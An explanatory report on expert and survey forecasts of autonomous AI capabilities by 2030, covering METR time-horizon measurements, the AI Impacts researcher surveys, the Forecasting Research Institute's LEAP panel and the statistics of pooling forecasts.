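# Expert forecasts of how fast autonomous AI will advance by 2030

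## What are the experts forecasting, and by what methods?

Forecasts of autonomous AI estimate what AI systems will be able to do without human supervision by a given date, and how widely people will use them. Many cover the period to the end of 2030, which is soon enough for governments and companies to plan for but leaves time for much to change. The forecasters include AI researchers, economists, experienced forecasters, civil servants and AI companies. Some expect AI to transform the world as early as 2027, while others expect no such change for decades. Much of this spread is real disagreement, but some of it arises because people use the same word for different things or answer different questions.

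An autonomous AI system, or agent, carries out tasks of many steps using tools, with little or no human supervision. For example, an agent can fix a program by opening its files, finding the fault, rewriting the code, running the tests and trying again if they fail, whereas a chatbot only explains what is wrong. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of possible futures for British policymakers, lists the move from passive chatbots to such agents among the main changes since 2023.

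Transformative AI means AI whose effect on society would be comparable to or greater than that of the Industrial Revolution. Because the definition depends on effects, testing a system is not enough to settle whether transformative AI has arrived. Some forecasters prefer a graded measure. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists placed AI on the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their broad effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Transformative AI would presumably begin around levels 8 and 9.

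Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work, but almost every forecaster makes that definition precise in a different way. The Forecasting Research Institute's strict definition, from spring 2026, requires a system that is on sale and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (November 2026) requires only that automated systems outperform humans on most tasks, so a system could meet its definition years before meeting the institute's.

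The research group AI Impacts uses other terms in its surveys of AI researchers. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is the point when machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

### Three dates that people confuse

A forecast about AI agents that can do a bookkeeper's job could refer to the date when the first one works in a laboratory, when a customer can buy one for less than a bookkeeper's wage, or when most firms have one. These dates can be years apart, but people often quote a forecast of one as if it were a forecast of another.

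The first gap arises because developers use systems before they sell them. The Indian Express reported that when METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, examined the AI company Anthropic in autumn 2026, Anthropic's staff were already working with unreleased models.

METR has also proposed a measure that accounts for price, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which a human and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is better value. METR tested six models on speeding up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already heavily optimised, and allowed each run up to $10,000. The estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Even the agents that made real progress became worse value than a person after a few thousand dollars, so being able to do the work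 didn't mean being able to do it at a sensible price. The test covered only one unusual task, and newer models have come out since.

The third date depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology into use after it becomes technically possible. For this reason, officials at the Government Office for Science score capability, access and adoption on separate scales. They generally assume that more capable systems will be used more widely, but accept that adoption could be low despite high capability if access is restricted or if law, culture and organisational habits get in the way.

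### Measuring a task by the time a person needs

Forecasters most often measure task difficulty using the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. For example, if a skilled programmer needs five hours to debug a complicated system, an agent with a five-hour time horizon at 50% success has about an even chance of finishing the job. The agent may take far less than five hours, because the time horizon measures the task's difficulty rather than the agent's running time.

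Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, splits the calculation into three steps. Researchers time human experts on many tasks, estimate how an AI model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and then find the task length at which that chance crosses a chosen threshold. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the humans are professionals with about five years' experience on average. Most are new to the particular problem, as a freelancer would be, so their times are probably longer than those of someone who already knows the code. Each task must also be a single connected piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

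METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, the predicted chance of success is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *k* sets how steeply success falls with length. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* noted. Those two figures imply a *k* of about 0.6, which is a gentle slope. Stretched out to a month of full-time work, the same curve would still give roughly one chance in nine, although METR had no tasks of that length to check it against.

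The same model could therefore be fairly described as able to do five-hour tasks or half-hour tasks, depending on the level of reliability. METR found that an agent running GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded on around a third of tasks lasting about one and a half to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate across tasks therefore doesn't mean a 50% chance on each one. Users can safely delegate the tasks they know the agent always completes, but if they don't know which those are, they must check everything. For some work, even 80% reliability is far too low.

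### Distributions, medians and scenarios

A careful forecaster assigns a probability to each year in which the event might happen, and to the possibility that it never does, rather than naming a single year. The median of this probability distribution is the year by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Two people with the same median can disagree sharply about the near future, because a median of 2035 is compatible with a one-in-five chance before 2030 or a much smaller one.

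A conditional forecast is a forecast of one thing on the assumption that another happens, and it is easy to misquote. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Assuming that this does happen, the median year was 2050. It is tempting to report that experts see an even chance of AGI by 2050. But half of 80% is 40%, so on these figures the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%, and it would not reach 50% until the late 2050s. (This treats the group's median answers as though one person had given them all, which is only approximately right.)

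A scenario is a coherent description of a possible future, and it need not have a probability. The Government Office for Science states that its scenarios "are not predictions" and gives no likelihoods for them. One can score a forecast once its date has passed, whereas a scenario was useful if it helped someone prepare, even if events turned out differently.

### Six ways to answer one question

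Will an AI agent complete a month-long software project, unaided, by the end of 2030? Such a project might start from a written specification that a good programmer, new to the code, would need a month to turn into a tested, working program. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) counted a month as 167 working hours. The question doesn't specify how reliably the agent must succeed. Some people would accept one success in nine attempts, while others would want eight in ten. "Unaided" is also ambiguous. Most projects that take humans months involve colleagues and managers, so the word might mean no help at all, or only the feedback that a human employee would get.

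The oldest method is the one-off opinion survey, in which researchers send a questionnaire to a large group, such as everyone who published at the main AI conferences, and pool the replies. They might ask for the probability that an agent will have finished such a project by 2030, or for the year by which the chance reaches 50%. A survey captures a wider range of opinion than any committee could. But each respondent answers alone, perhaps in a few minutes, and with their own idea of what "unaided" means. A second survey some years later will reach a partly different group, which makes it hard to tell whether different results mean that people changed their minds or that different people replied.

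A repeated panel addresses that difficulty by surveying the same people again. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. In spring 2026 the institute could compare the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters with those the same people had given nine months before. It has also asked the panel a question similar to the software one, which is when an AI model will reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. For the month-long project, the organisers would write an equally exact rule and ask again each year. They would then know who had changed their forecasts and in which direction, though the whole panel could change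 in the same direction and still be wrong.

Participants in a Delphi study see one another's reasoning but not one another's names. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues took 272 experts through three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts gave ratings and written reasons, saw the anonymous results, and could then revise their answers. They rated the severity of 24 AI risks, not the timing of any capability, but the procedure is easy to apply to timing. For example, a first round on the software project might produce a wide spread of forecasts, and the written reasons might show that half the panel had assumed a human would be available to answer the agent's questions. Clarifying the wording should remove that part of the disagreement. Anonymity also reduces the influence of famous experts, but it cannot correct for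 who agreed to take part. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for surveys of AI risk may be more worried than their peers.

Officials running a scenario exercise would ask what the country should do if the answer turned out to be yes and what it should do if it were no, without estimating the probability of either. For its first set of scenarios, in 2023, the Government Office for Science took five major uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. It discarded incoherent combinations until 13 remained, then had experts vote for the five most informative. The 2026 set has six uncertainties. In its "Slow Burn" scenario, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 but still struggles with open-ended work and occasionally needs a person to step in, so the month-long project would probably fail. In "Augmented Growth", AI can do most of what a remote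 worker does, but people stay involved in most tasks. An agent in that scenario might well be able to finish the project, but few employers would let it try unsupervised.

Trend extrapolation starts from measurements. A 167-hour month is about five doublings from a five-hour horizon, which would take two and a half years if each doubling took six months, or twenty months if each took four. METR's original work found a long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months, which METR said would reach one month in 2030. Forecasters still have to use judgement to choose the trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how the older trend gave her somewhat less than 20 hours for the end of 2026, and how she raised this to a median of 24 because recent growth looked faster. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours, and by March she already thought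 the forecast much too cautious. Extrapolating to a month also goes well beyond the measurements, since METR (2026) pointed out that as of March 2026 the test suite had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours.

A causal model is meant to represent what produces the trend. Its builder writes equations that link factors such as computing power and research effort to progress, and may include AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. She then runs the model many times with different assumptions to get a distribution of dates for the software project. Unlike a straight-line extrapolation, such a model can show the trend bending. It also suits conditional forecasts, because she can change an assumption and run it again. But someone has to guess the unknown quantities. In the AI Futures Model, from the group that wrote the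 "AI 2027" scenario, a single parameter governs how much harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. METR observed that changing this parameter alone can move the forecast arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050. A METR researcher has since published a simpler version, which METR (2026) listed among its February work.

### Where autonomous systems stand in December 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that public models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs and becoming harder to measure. In May METR had put the 80% horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, the length of task it can complete with 80% reliability, at a little over three hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That month METR also warned that its task suite gave unreliable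 results above 16 hours. Models do less well at work that calls for judgement than at coding. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also find everyday work inside an AI company harder than the tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the company's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone in October, with success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that the 80% horizon for such work is only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam finds a gap of more than thirtyfold between those figures and current estimates on METR's scale. Perhaps tenfold of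 that arises because the tests are timed on newcomers, while company staff know their own code. Anthropic's strongest systems are the hardest to assess, because the company redacted most of the evidence that its assessors considered most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

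## What do surveys of AI researchers expect?

The longest-running survey of AI researchers' expectations is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts has carried out four times. It had 352 respondents in 2016 and 738 in 2022, all of whom had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. In 2023 AI Impacts began inviting authors from six venues, and 2,778 people took part. The latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but its respondents answered in December 2024, before the release of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

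For that round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The addresses belonged to researchers who had published in 2023 at any of six leading venues (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR). About 10%, or 2,052 people, replied. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

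Because AI Impacts invites published authors, it doesn't have to decide who counts as an expert, but it misses people who build AI systems without publishing. The leading AI companies have published less and less at these six venues in recent years, so AI Impacts thinks their researchers, who work with the most advanced systems before anyone else sees them, are probably under-represented.

### How the dates have moved

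The best-known result is the year by which respondents, taken together, see a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts tells respondents to consider what is feasible, not what people have adopted, and to assume that no disaster interrupts scientific work. Even so, HLMI is very demanding because its definition covers every task, physical as well as intellectual, as the blogger thezvi pointed out in *AI Impacts Survey*. An AI agent could run month-long software projects alone while HLMI remained far off because robots still couldn't repair roofs more cheaply than human roofers.

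AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061. That date was about 2060 in the 2022 survey (AI Impacts has given both 2059 and 2060), 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years.

Almost all of that change came after 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey of 296 researchers from NeurIPS and ICML, which also gave a 50% date of 2060. So three groups of researchers, surveyed over six years, gave nearly the same answer. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the next round, fourteen months after the 2022 one, gave a date 13 years earlier. AI Impacts had also expanded from two venues to six, so part of the drop may have come from asking different people. But the questions hardly changed, and the date moved another five years earlier in the following round,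 which used the same six venues, so most of the shift is probably a real change of opinion. A round taken today would probably give an even earlier date.

The forecast date for full automation of labour (FAOL), which concerns whole occupations rather than tasks, has moved further than the date for tasks but is still much later. It was 2164 in 2022, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in December 2024. The first two estimates were made fourteen months apart and differ by 48 years, so it is hard to put much weight on the forecast.

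### What respondents expect before 2030

In the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that the pooled forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the same data and reported that the pooled chance reaches 20% in 2031. These figures imply a little under one chance in five by the end of 2030, even though the 50% date is in the 2040s. For FAOL, the pooled chance did not reach 10% until 2037.

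The 2023 respondents' pooled forecasts also gave AI at least a 50% chance of reaching each of three narrower milestones by 2028: building a payment-processing website from scratch, downloading and fine-tuning a large language model, and writing a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new work. The first two are tasks for an autonomous agent, though a skilled programmer would probably need only days for either.

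These answers imply that in 2023 researchers thought AI was more likely than not to do useful software work autonomously within five years, but unlikely to surpass human workers completely by 2030. The first expectation matters more for planning up to 2030, and quoting only the 2042 date leaves it out.

### Two similar milestones, 56 years apart

In the latest round, the 50% date for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 56 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). This is odd, because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could do the whole job of a nurse or a surveyor better and more cheaply too. HLMI therefore seems to guarantee FAOL, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI.

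AI Impacts assigns many of its questions at random, so the people who answered about tasks and those who answered about occupations should have similar views on average. The difference must come mostly from the questions. Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers don't know why the difference is so large, though they think the definitions and the way they asked the questions contribute. A possible explanation is that "every task" is abstract, whereas "every occupation" makes people think of particular jobs, such as a surgeon's, and of everything that could delay their automation. Respondents may also be thinking about whether society would let machines do those jobs, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

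The difference is just as clear in the raw answers. In 2023, AI Impacts asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. According to Adamczewski, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 round, in which the median for FAOL was 100 years. AI Impacts asked the other half of the 2023 respondents how likely the outcome was within a set number of years. Their median answer for 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

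Forecasts also differed greatly depending on whether respondents were asked for a year or a probability. Respondents asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing gave a median of 20 years, or about 2043. Among those asked for the probability by a given year, the median was only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years, or about 2063. AI Impacts found the same pattern when it asked about single occupations. The median respondent who gave probabilities saw a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, but only about 15% of those who gave years put the 50% date at 2043 or later.

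Respondents who are unsure may favor small numbers, which would produce early forecasts when the survey asks for a number of years and late ones when it asks for a probability. Whatever the cause, many respondents evidently don't have a settled date in mind. Whether the survey asks about tasks or occupations alone changes the result by 56 years, about three times as much as opinion about HLMI has shifted since 2016.

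### How three answers become one date

Each respondent to the AI Impacts survey gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The organisers combine thousands of these pairs, from people who answered different questions, to estimate that HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2042.

They begin by fitting a curve to each person's answers, so that they can read off a probability for any year. In past rounds they used the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, one for the shape and one for the scale. For each respondent they chose the curve with the smallest total squared error at the three points. They then averaged the curves. If *F*₁(*t*) is the first person's probability that HLMI will exist by year *t*, and there are *n* people, the pooled probability is

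*P*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*

and the headline date is the year in which *P*(*t*) reaches 50%.

Suppose that Ana and Ben are the only respondents. Ana gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, 50% by 2032 and 90% by 2050. Ben gives it 10% by 2050, 50% by 2090 and 90% by 2150. Assume that the fitted curves pass through these points. In 2032 Ana's probability is 50% and Ben's is perhaps 2%, so the average is 26%. In 2050 Ana's is 90% and Ben's is 10%, so the average is 50%, and the headline date is 2050. That is 18 years after Ana's 50% date, 40 years before Ben's and 11 years before the midpoint of the two, 2061. The headline "researchers expect HLMI in 2050" would misdescribe both respondents, because Ana is almost sure that HLMI will exist by then and Ben is almost sure that it won't.

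One could instead take the median probability in each year. If Carl joins them and gives a 30% chance by 2050 and 50% by 2060, the average for 2050 drops to 43%, but the median is Carl's 30%. The median reaches 50% in 2060, while the average reaches that level a few years sooner because Ana's very high probabilities raise it.

Averaging the years themselves would be worse, because a few people gave enormous numbers. In the 2023 data, the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

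Adamczewski analysed the 2023 answers in several ways. The table compares the original method, applied to each milestone separately, with his preferred analysis, which combines the two milestones, uses more flexible curves and takes the median.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
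| FAOL, average of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both milestones combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The published FAOL date of 2116 differs slightly from Adamczewski's reconstruction. The year 2843 is so late because the method averages respondents' probabilities. If more than a fifth of respondents think that FAOL will almost certainly not happen for centuries, the average cannot reach 80% until their curves start to rise. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large group of respondents with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near 100%, so few people held a view close to the average.

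The choice of curve hardly changed the pooled result, even though some individual fits were terrible. A gamma distribution can match two points exactly but usually not three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. The choice between mean and median changed the pooled result a lot, and Adamczewski had very low confidence that his choice of the median was an improvement.

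The theory of combining probabilities doesn't settle which average to use. The ordinary average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%. If the more sceptical person lowers her estimate tenfold, to 0.1%, the average falls only to 5.05%. Averaging the odds geometrically, which means multiplying them and taking the root, gives 3.2% and 1.0% instead. This larger drop is reasonable if she has good grounds for such an extreme probability, but not if she is overconfident. Adamczewski could not apply this method to the survey without altering the data, because many fitted curves were practically at 0% or 100%, and a single zero makes the whole result zero.

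For 2030, the pooled figure of nearly 20% for HLMI is probably higher than the typical respondent's estimate. Among respondents who gave a probability for HLMI within ten years of 2023, the mean was 18% but the median was 10%. At least 15% of them answered 0%, and at least 15% answered 50% or more. A minority who thought HLMI quite likely by 2033 pulled the mean up. Adamczewski recommends reporting at least two points on the forecast curve, along with the range of opinion, and never only the year when the probability reaches 50%. In his combined analysis, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% that all tasks or occupations would be automated by 2048.

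### Who replied, and who didn't

Nine out of ten people invited to the latest round did not reply, and if their views differ from those of the people who did, no statistical method can recover the right answer. When Katja Grace, who leads the survey, posted *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) about the 2023 round, a reader called lilly argued that the 15% response rate was too low to trust. The reader suspected that many researchers who weren't concerned about AI risk had never opened the survey and would have answered differently.

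Grace replied to criticism of this kind in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so most recipients could not have declined because the survey asked about risk. AI Impacts paid respondents, typically $50 each, to attract people with no special interest in the subject. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end, and people answered 96% of the ordinary questions they saw. The question they skipped most often was when machines would be able to replace AI researchers. A 15% response rate is not unusual either. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but its estimate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was only about 10%.

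Grace's best evidence that worried people did not dominate the sample comes from respondents who said they had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have taken part because they cared strongly about AI safety, yet their median probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Only about 10% of respondents said they had a particular interest in the topic. The 2024 answers also suggest that worried people did not dominate. Portfolio reports that 34% of respondents preferred faster AI development over the next five years and 34% preferred slower.

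This answers lilly's objection fairly well on risk, but less well on dates. A researcher who thinks talk of human-level AI is silly might ignore the survey, and her missing answer would make the pooled date too early. Grace accepts that some people decline because of their opinions. She cites a tiny informal poll suggesting that they could be about 10% of those who didn't reply, though she doubts there are that many. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also raises the possibility that surveys of AI researchers over-represent people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

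Some known gaps in the sample bias the forecast in the opposite direction. In 2023, people who had studied for their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier than other respondents did. Better coverage of this group would have made the forecast date earlier.

Surveys of AI researchers would probably forecast faster progress if they included more people from the leading AI companies. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, some from companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind and some from universities. The academics were more sceptical that AI progress would become explosive. Of the 25, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable coding and research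 systems for their own use. If that happens, outside researchers will increasingly base their forecasts on outdated systems.

Employees of at least one AI company expect very fast progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Anthropic employees and American adults, and found that 91% of the employees and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the employees also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. The employees' forecasts deserve attention because they have seen unreleased systems. But people who believe AI will soon be very powerful are more likely to join such a company, and its employees gain financially if it succeeds, so their forecasts can't simply replace those of the wider field.

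### Other surveys of people in the field

AI safety specialists also forecast much earlier dates than the AI Impacts respondents did. In February 2026, people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and existential risk research, answered questions about AGI. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033 and the mean was 2034.

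This is nine years earlier than the AI Impacts date for HLMI, but the two surveys differ in several ways. AGI is usually an easier standard than HLMI because it doesn't require cheap robots that can do every physical job. The safety specialists also answered fourteen months later, after a period of fast progress. The organisers invited them for their prominence in a field that attracts people who think powerful AI is coming soon and may be dangerous. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 was 25%, whereas the median AI Impacts respondent in 2024 gave a 10% chance to such outcomes from AI. The survey is useful for learning what this small group believes, but not what AI researchers in general think.

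For a report published in 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, about two thirds of them academics. It found that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. The respondents weren't giving a date, though journalists often cite the result as evidence that AGI is far away. Someone who thinks that scaling alone will fail may still expect researchers to find the missing ideas within a few years. It is also unclear what counts as a current approach, because AI companies now rely heavily on training methods that were new or little used a few years ago. The sample has the same weakness as the AI Impacts one, because few respondents work at the companies doing the scaling.

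In October 2026 the online publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers about AGI, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech. The respondents had written or contributed to work on AI, including papers not yet peer-reviewed. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Of the respondents, 22% thought that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. In total, about two thirds thought that AGI already existed or expected it by late 2031. Only 4% thought it impossible.

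In the poll, 52% of respondents said AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, 26% said current methods might be enough, and 19% said they were enough. Since 66% expected AGI within five years or thought it had already arrived, at least 18% must have held that view while also thinking a breakthrough was necessary. Doubts about current methods therefore don't necessarily mean that someone expects slow progress.

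This poll doesn't show that the typical researcher's forecast has moved from 2042 to the next few years. Cybernews's definition doesn't require superiority at every task or low cost, so some respondents could apply it to systems already on sale. The sample is also small. Even if Cybernews had picked its 103 respondents at random from the whole field, the two-thirds figure would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

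## What do expert panels and skilled forecasters expect by 2030?

The Forecasting Research Institute designed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to avoid several weaknesses of one-off surveys. LEAP includes economists and policy specialists as well as AI researchers, surveys the same people repeatedly, and words most questions so that the answers can be checked later. The panel expects AI agents to handle day-long software tasks by about 2030, but doesn't expect machines to match professionals across all intellectual work until much later. Some other groups of skilled forecasters expect machines to reach that level within a few years.

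### How LEAP works

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute began the surveys in June 2025 and runs them in roughly monthly waves. Not everyone answers each time; 277 of the experts took part in the second wave (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025).

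The institute wanted the kind of experts policymakers would consult. It looked for computer scientists who were among the most-cited authors or had written the top-rated papers at leading AI conferences. The economists were mainly people who had published well-cited work on AI and technology, belonged to an existing panel of prominent American economists, or attended conferences on the economics of AI. From industry, the institute invited contributors to leading models and employees of well-funded AI companies, and for policy it invited research staff at influential institutions. It also accepted recommendations from people it had invited, usually if the person recommended would have qualified anyway or had enough academic citations.

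Only 280 of the roughly 4,000 people on these lists had completed a survey when Murphy and colleagues published their paper. Industry had the lowest rate, at 57 out of 1,640. The institute gives more weight to respondents from under-represented groups, so that the panel resembles the original list in observable characteristics. This weighting hardly changed the main results, but it can't correct for differences in opinion within a group. If the engineers who ignored the invitation expect faster progress than those who accepted, the results won't show it. Only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so relatively few people on the LEAP panel have seen the most advanced systems.

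Murphy and colleagues found little difference between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, so the results are less likely to depend on the mix of professions. However, this is weak evidence about employees of the leading companies, because they are a small part of the industry group.

Panellists put a lot of work into their answers. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster 90. They also explained their reasoning in writing, and the institute pays them partly according to how accurate they turn out to be. For this it uses proper scoring rules, which are formulas that reward people for reporting what they really believe. The best known is the Brier score, which penalises a forecaster by the square of the difference between her stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1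 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she believes the chance is *p* but reports *q*, she should expect a penalty of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Someone who believes the chance is 30% expects a penalty of 0.21 if she says so, and 0.25 if she says either 10% or 50%. The incentive works only if the institute can settle the question while it is still paying people. It can't reward anyone in 2028 for a good forecast about 2050, so it hopes to find out whether people who do well on short-term questions also have distinctive views about the long term.

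### The first forecasts, from 2025

In the first three waves, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by the end of 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of math problems that might each take a PhD student several days. The median member of the public expected 50%. Nearly a quarter of the experts expected a score of at least 90%, the level at which the institute would consider the benchmark saturated. The experts also expected wider use of AI. Their median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030.

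These medians don't show how much doubt there is, which is a lot. For many questions, panellists give a middle forecast, a low one that they think has a one-in-four chance of being too high, and a high one that they think has a one-in-four chance of being too low. This lets the institute separate each person's uncertainty from the disagreement between people. The variation would come entirely from uncertainty if all the experts gave the same wide range, and entirely from disagreement if they gave exact figures that differed. Across the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues attributed 49% of the variation to uncertainty and 51% to disagreement. A policymaker who knew which expert to trust would therefore still face about half of the variation.

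### What changed by spring 2026

In Wave 8, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute repeated a question from the first wave about AI's impact by 2040. Panellists divided their probability among the levels of the Technological Richter Scale. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, where the scale places electricity, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers, while the public expected less impact.

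Murphy and colleagues use the Industrial Revolution as an example of a level 9 technology, so transformative AI would need to reach level 9 or 10. The average expert's probabilities for those two levels by 2040 add up to 35%, only slightly above the 32% in the first wave.

The people who answered both times raised their forecasts slightly on average. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one. The change is clearer in the level each person thought most likely. The share of experts who chose level 8 rose from 38% to 53%, and the most popular choice among superforecasters moved from level 7 to level 8.

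Wave 8 also asked about AGI, which the institute defines strictly, with a limit on running costs. For work that an employer would pay an accountant $60 to do, the system can cost at most $300 to run. It must also succeed in every mainly non-physical occupation, so difficulty with just one could delay AGI by years.

The median expert thought it 80% likely that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047. Without assuming agreement by 2100, the experts' chance by 2039 falls to 20%, and their chance by 2030 must be lower, presumably much lower. Some of the delay may come from the panel itself, because a majority might take a few years to accept that a system meets the definition.

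### The eight-hour software task

Panellists expected much earlier dates for a narrower skill, an 80% success rate on software tasks of eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would reach this level by 2030. The median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

The institute also asked for forecasts of the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months. The table shows when each group would have expected a model to reach eight hours if it thought this growth would continue.

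| Group | Forecast 80% horizon, end of 2026 | Eight hours at the same pace | Group's forecast for eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | September 2027 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | September 2027 | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | December 2027 | 2037 |

Every group's long-term forecast was later than its short-term forecast would suggest. Panellists may have expected progress to slow down after 2026, or doubted that anyone could measure such long tasks. But the public's date is ten years later than a continued trend would give, and many people probably answered the two questions without checking whether their answers were consistent.

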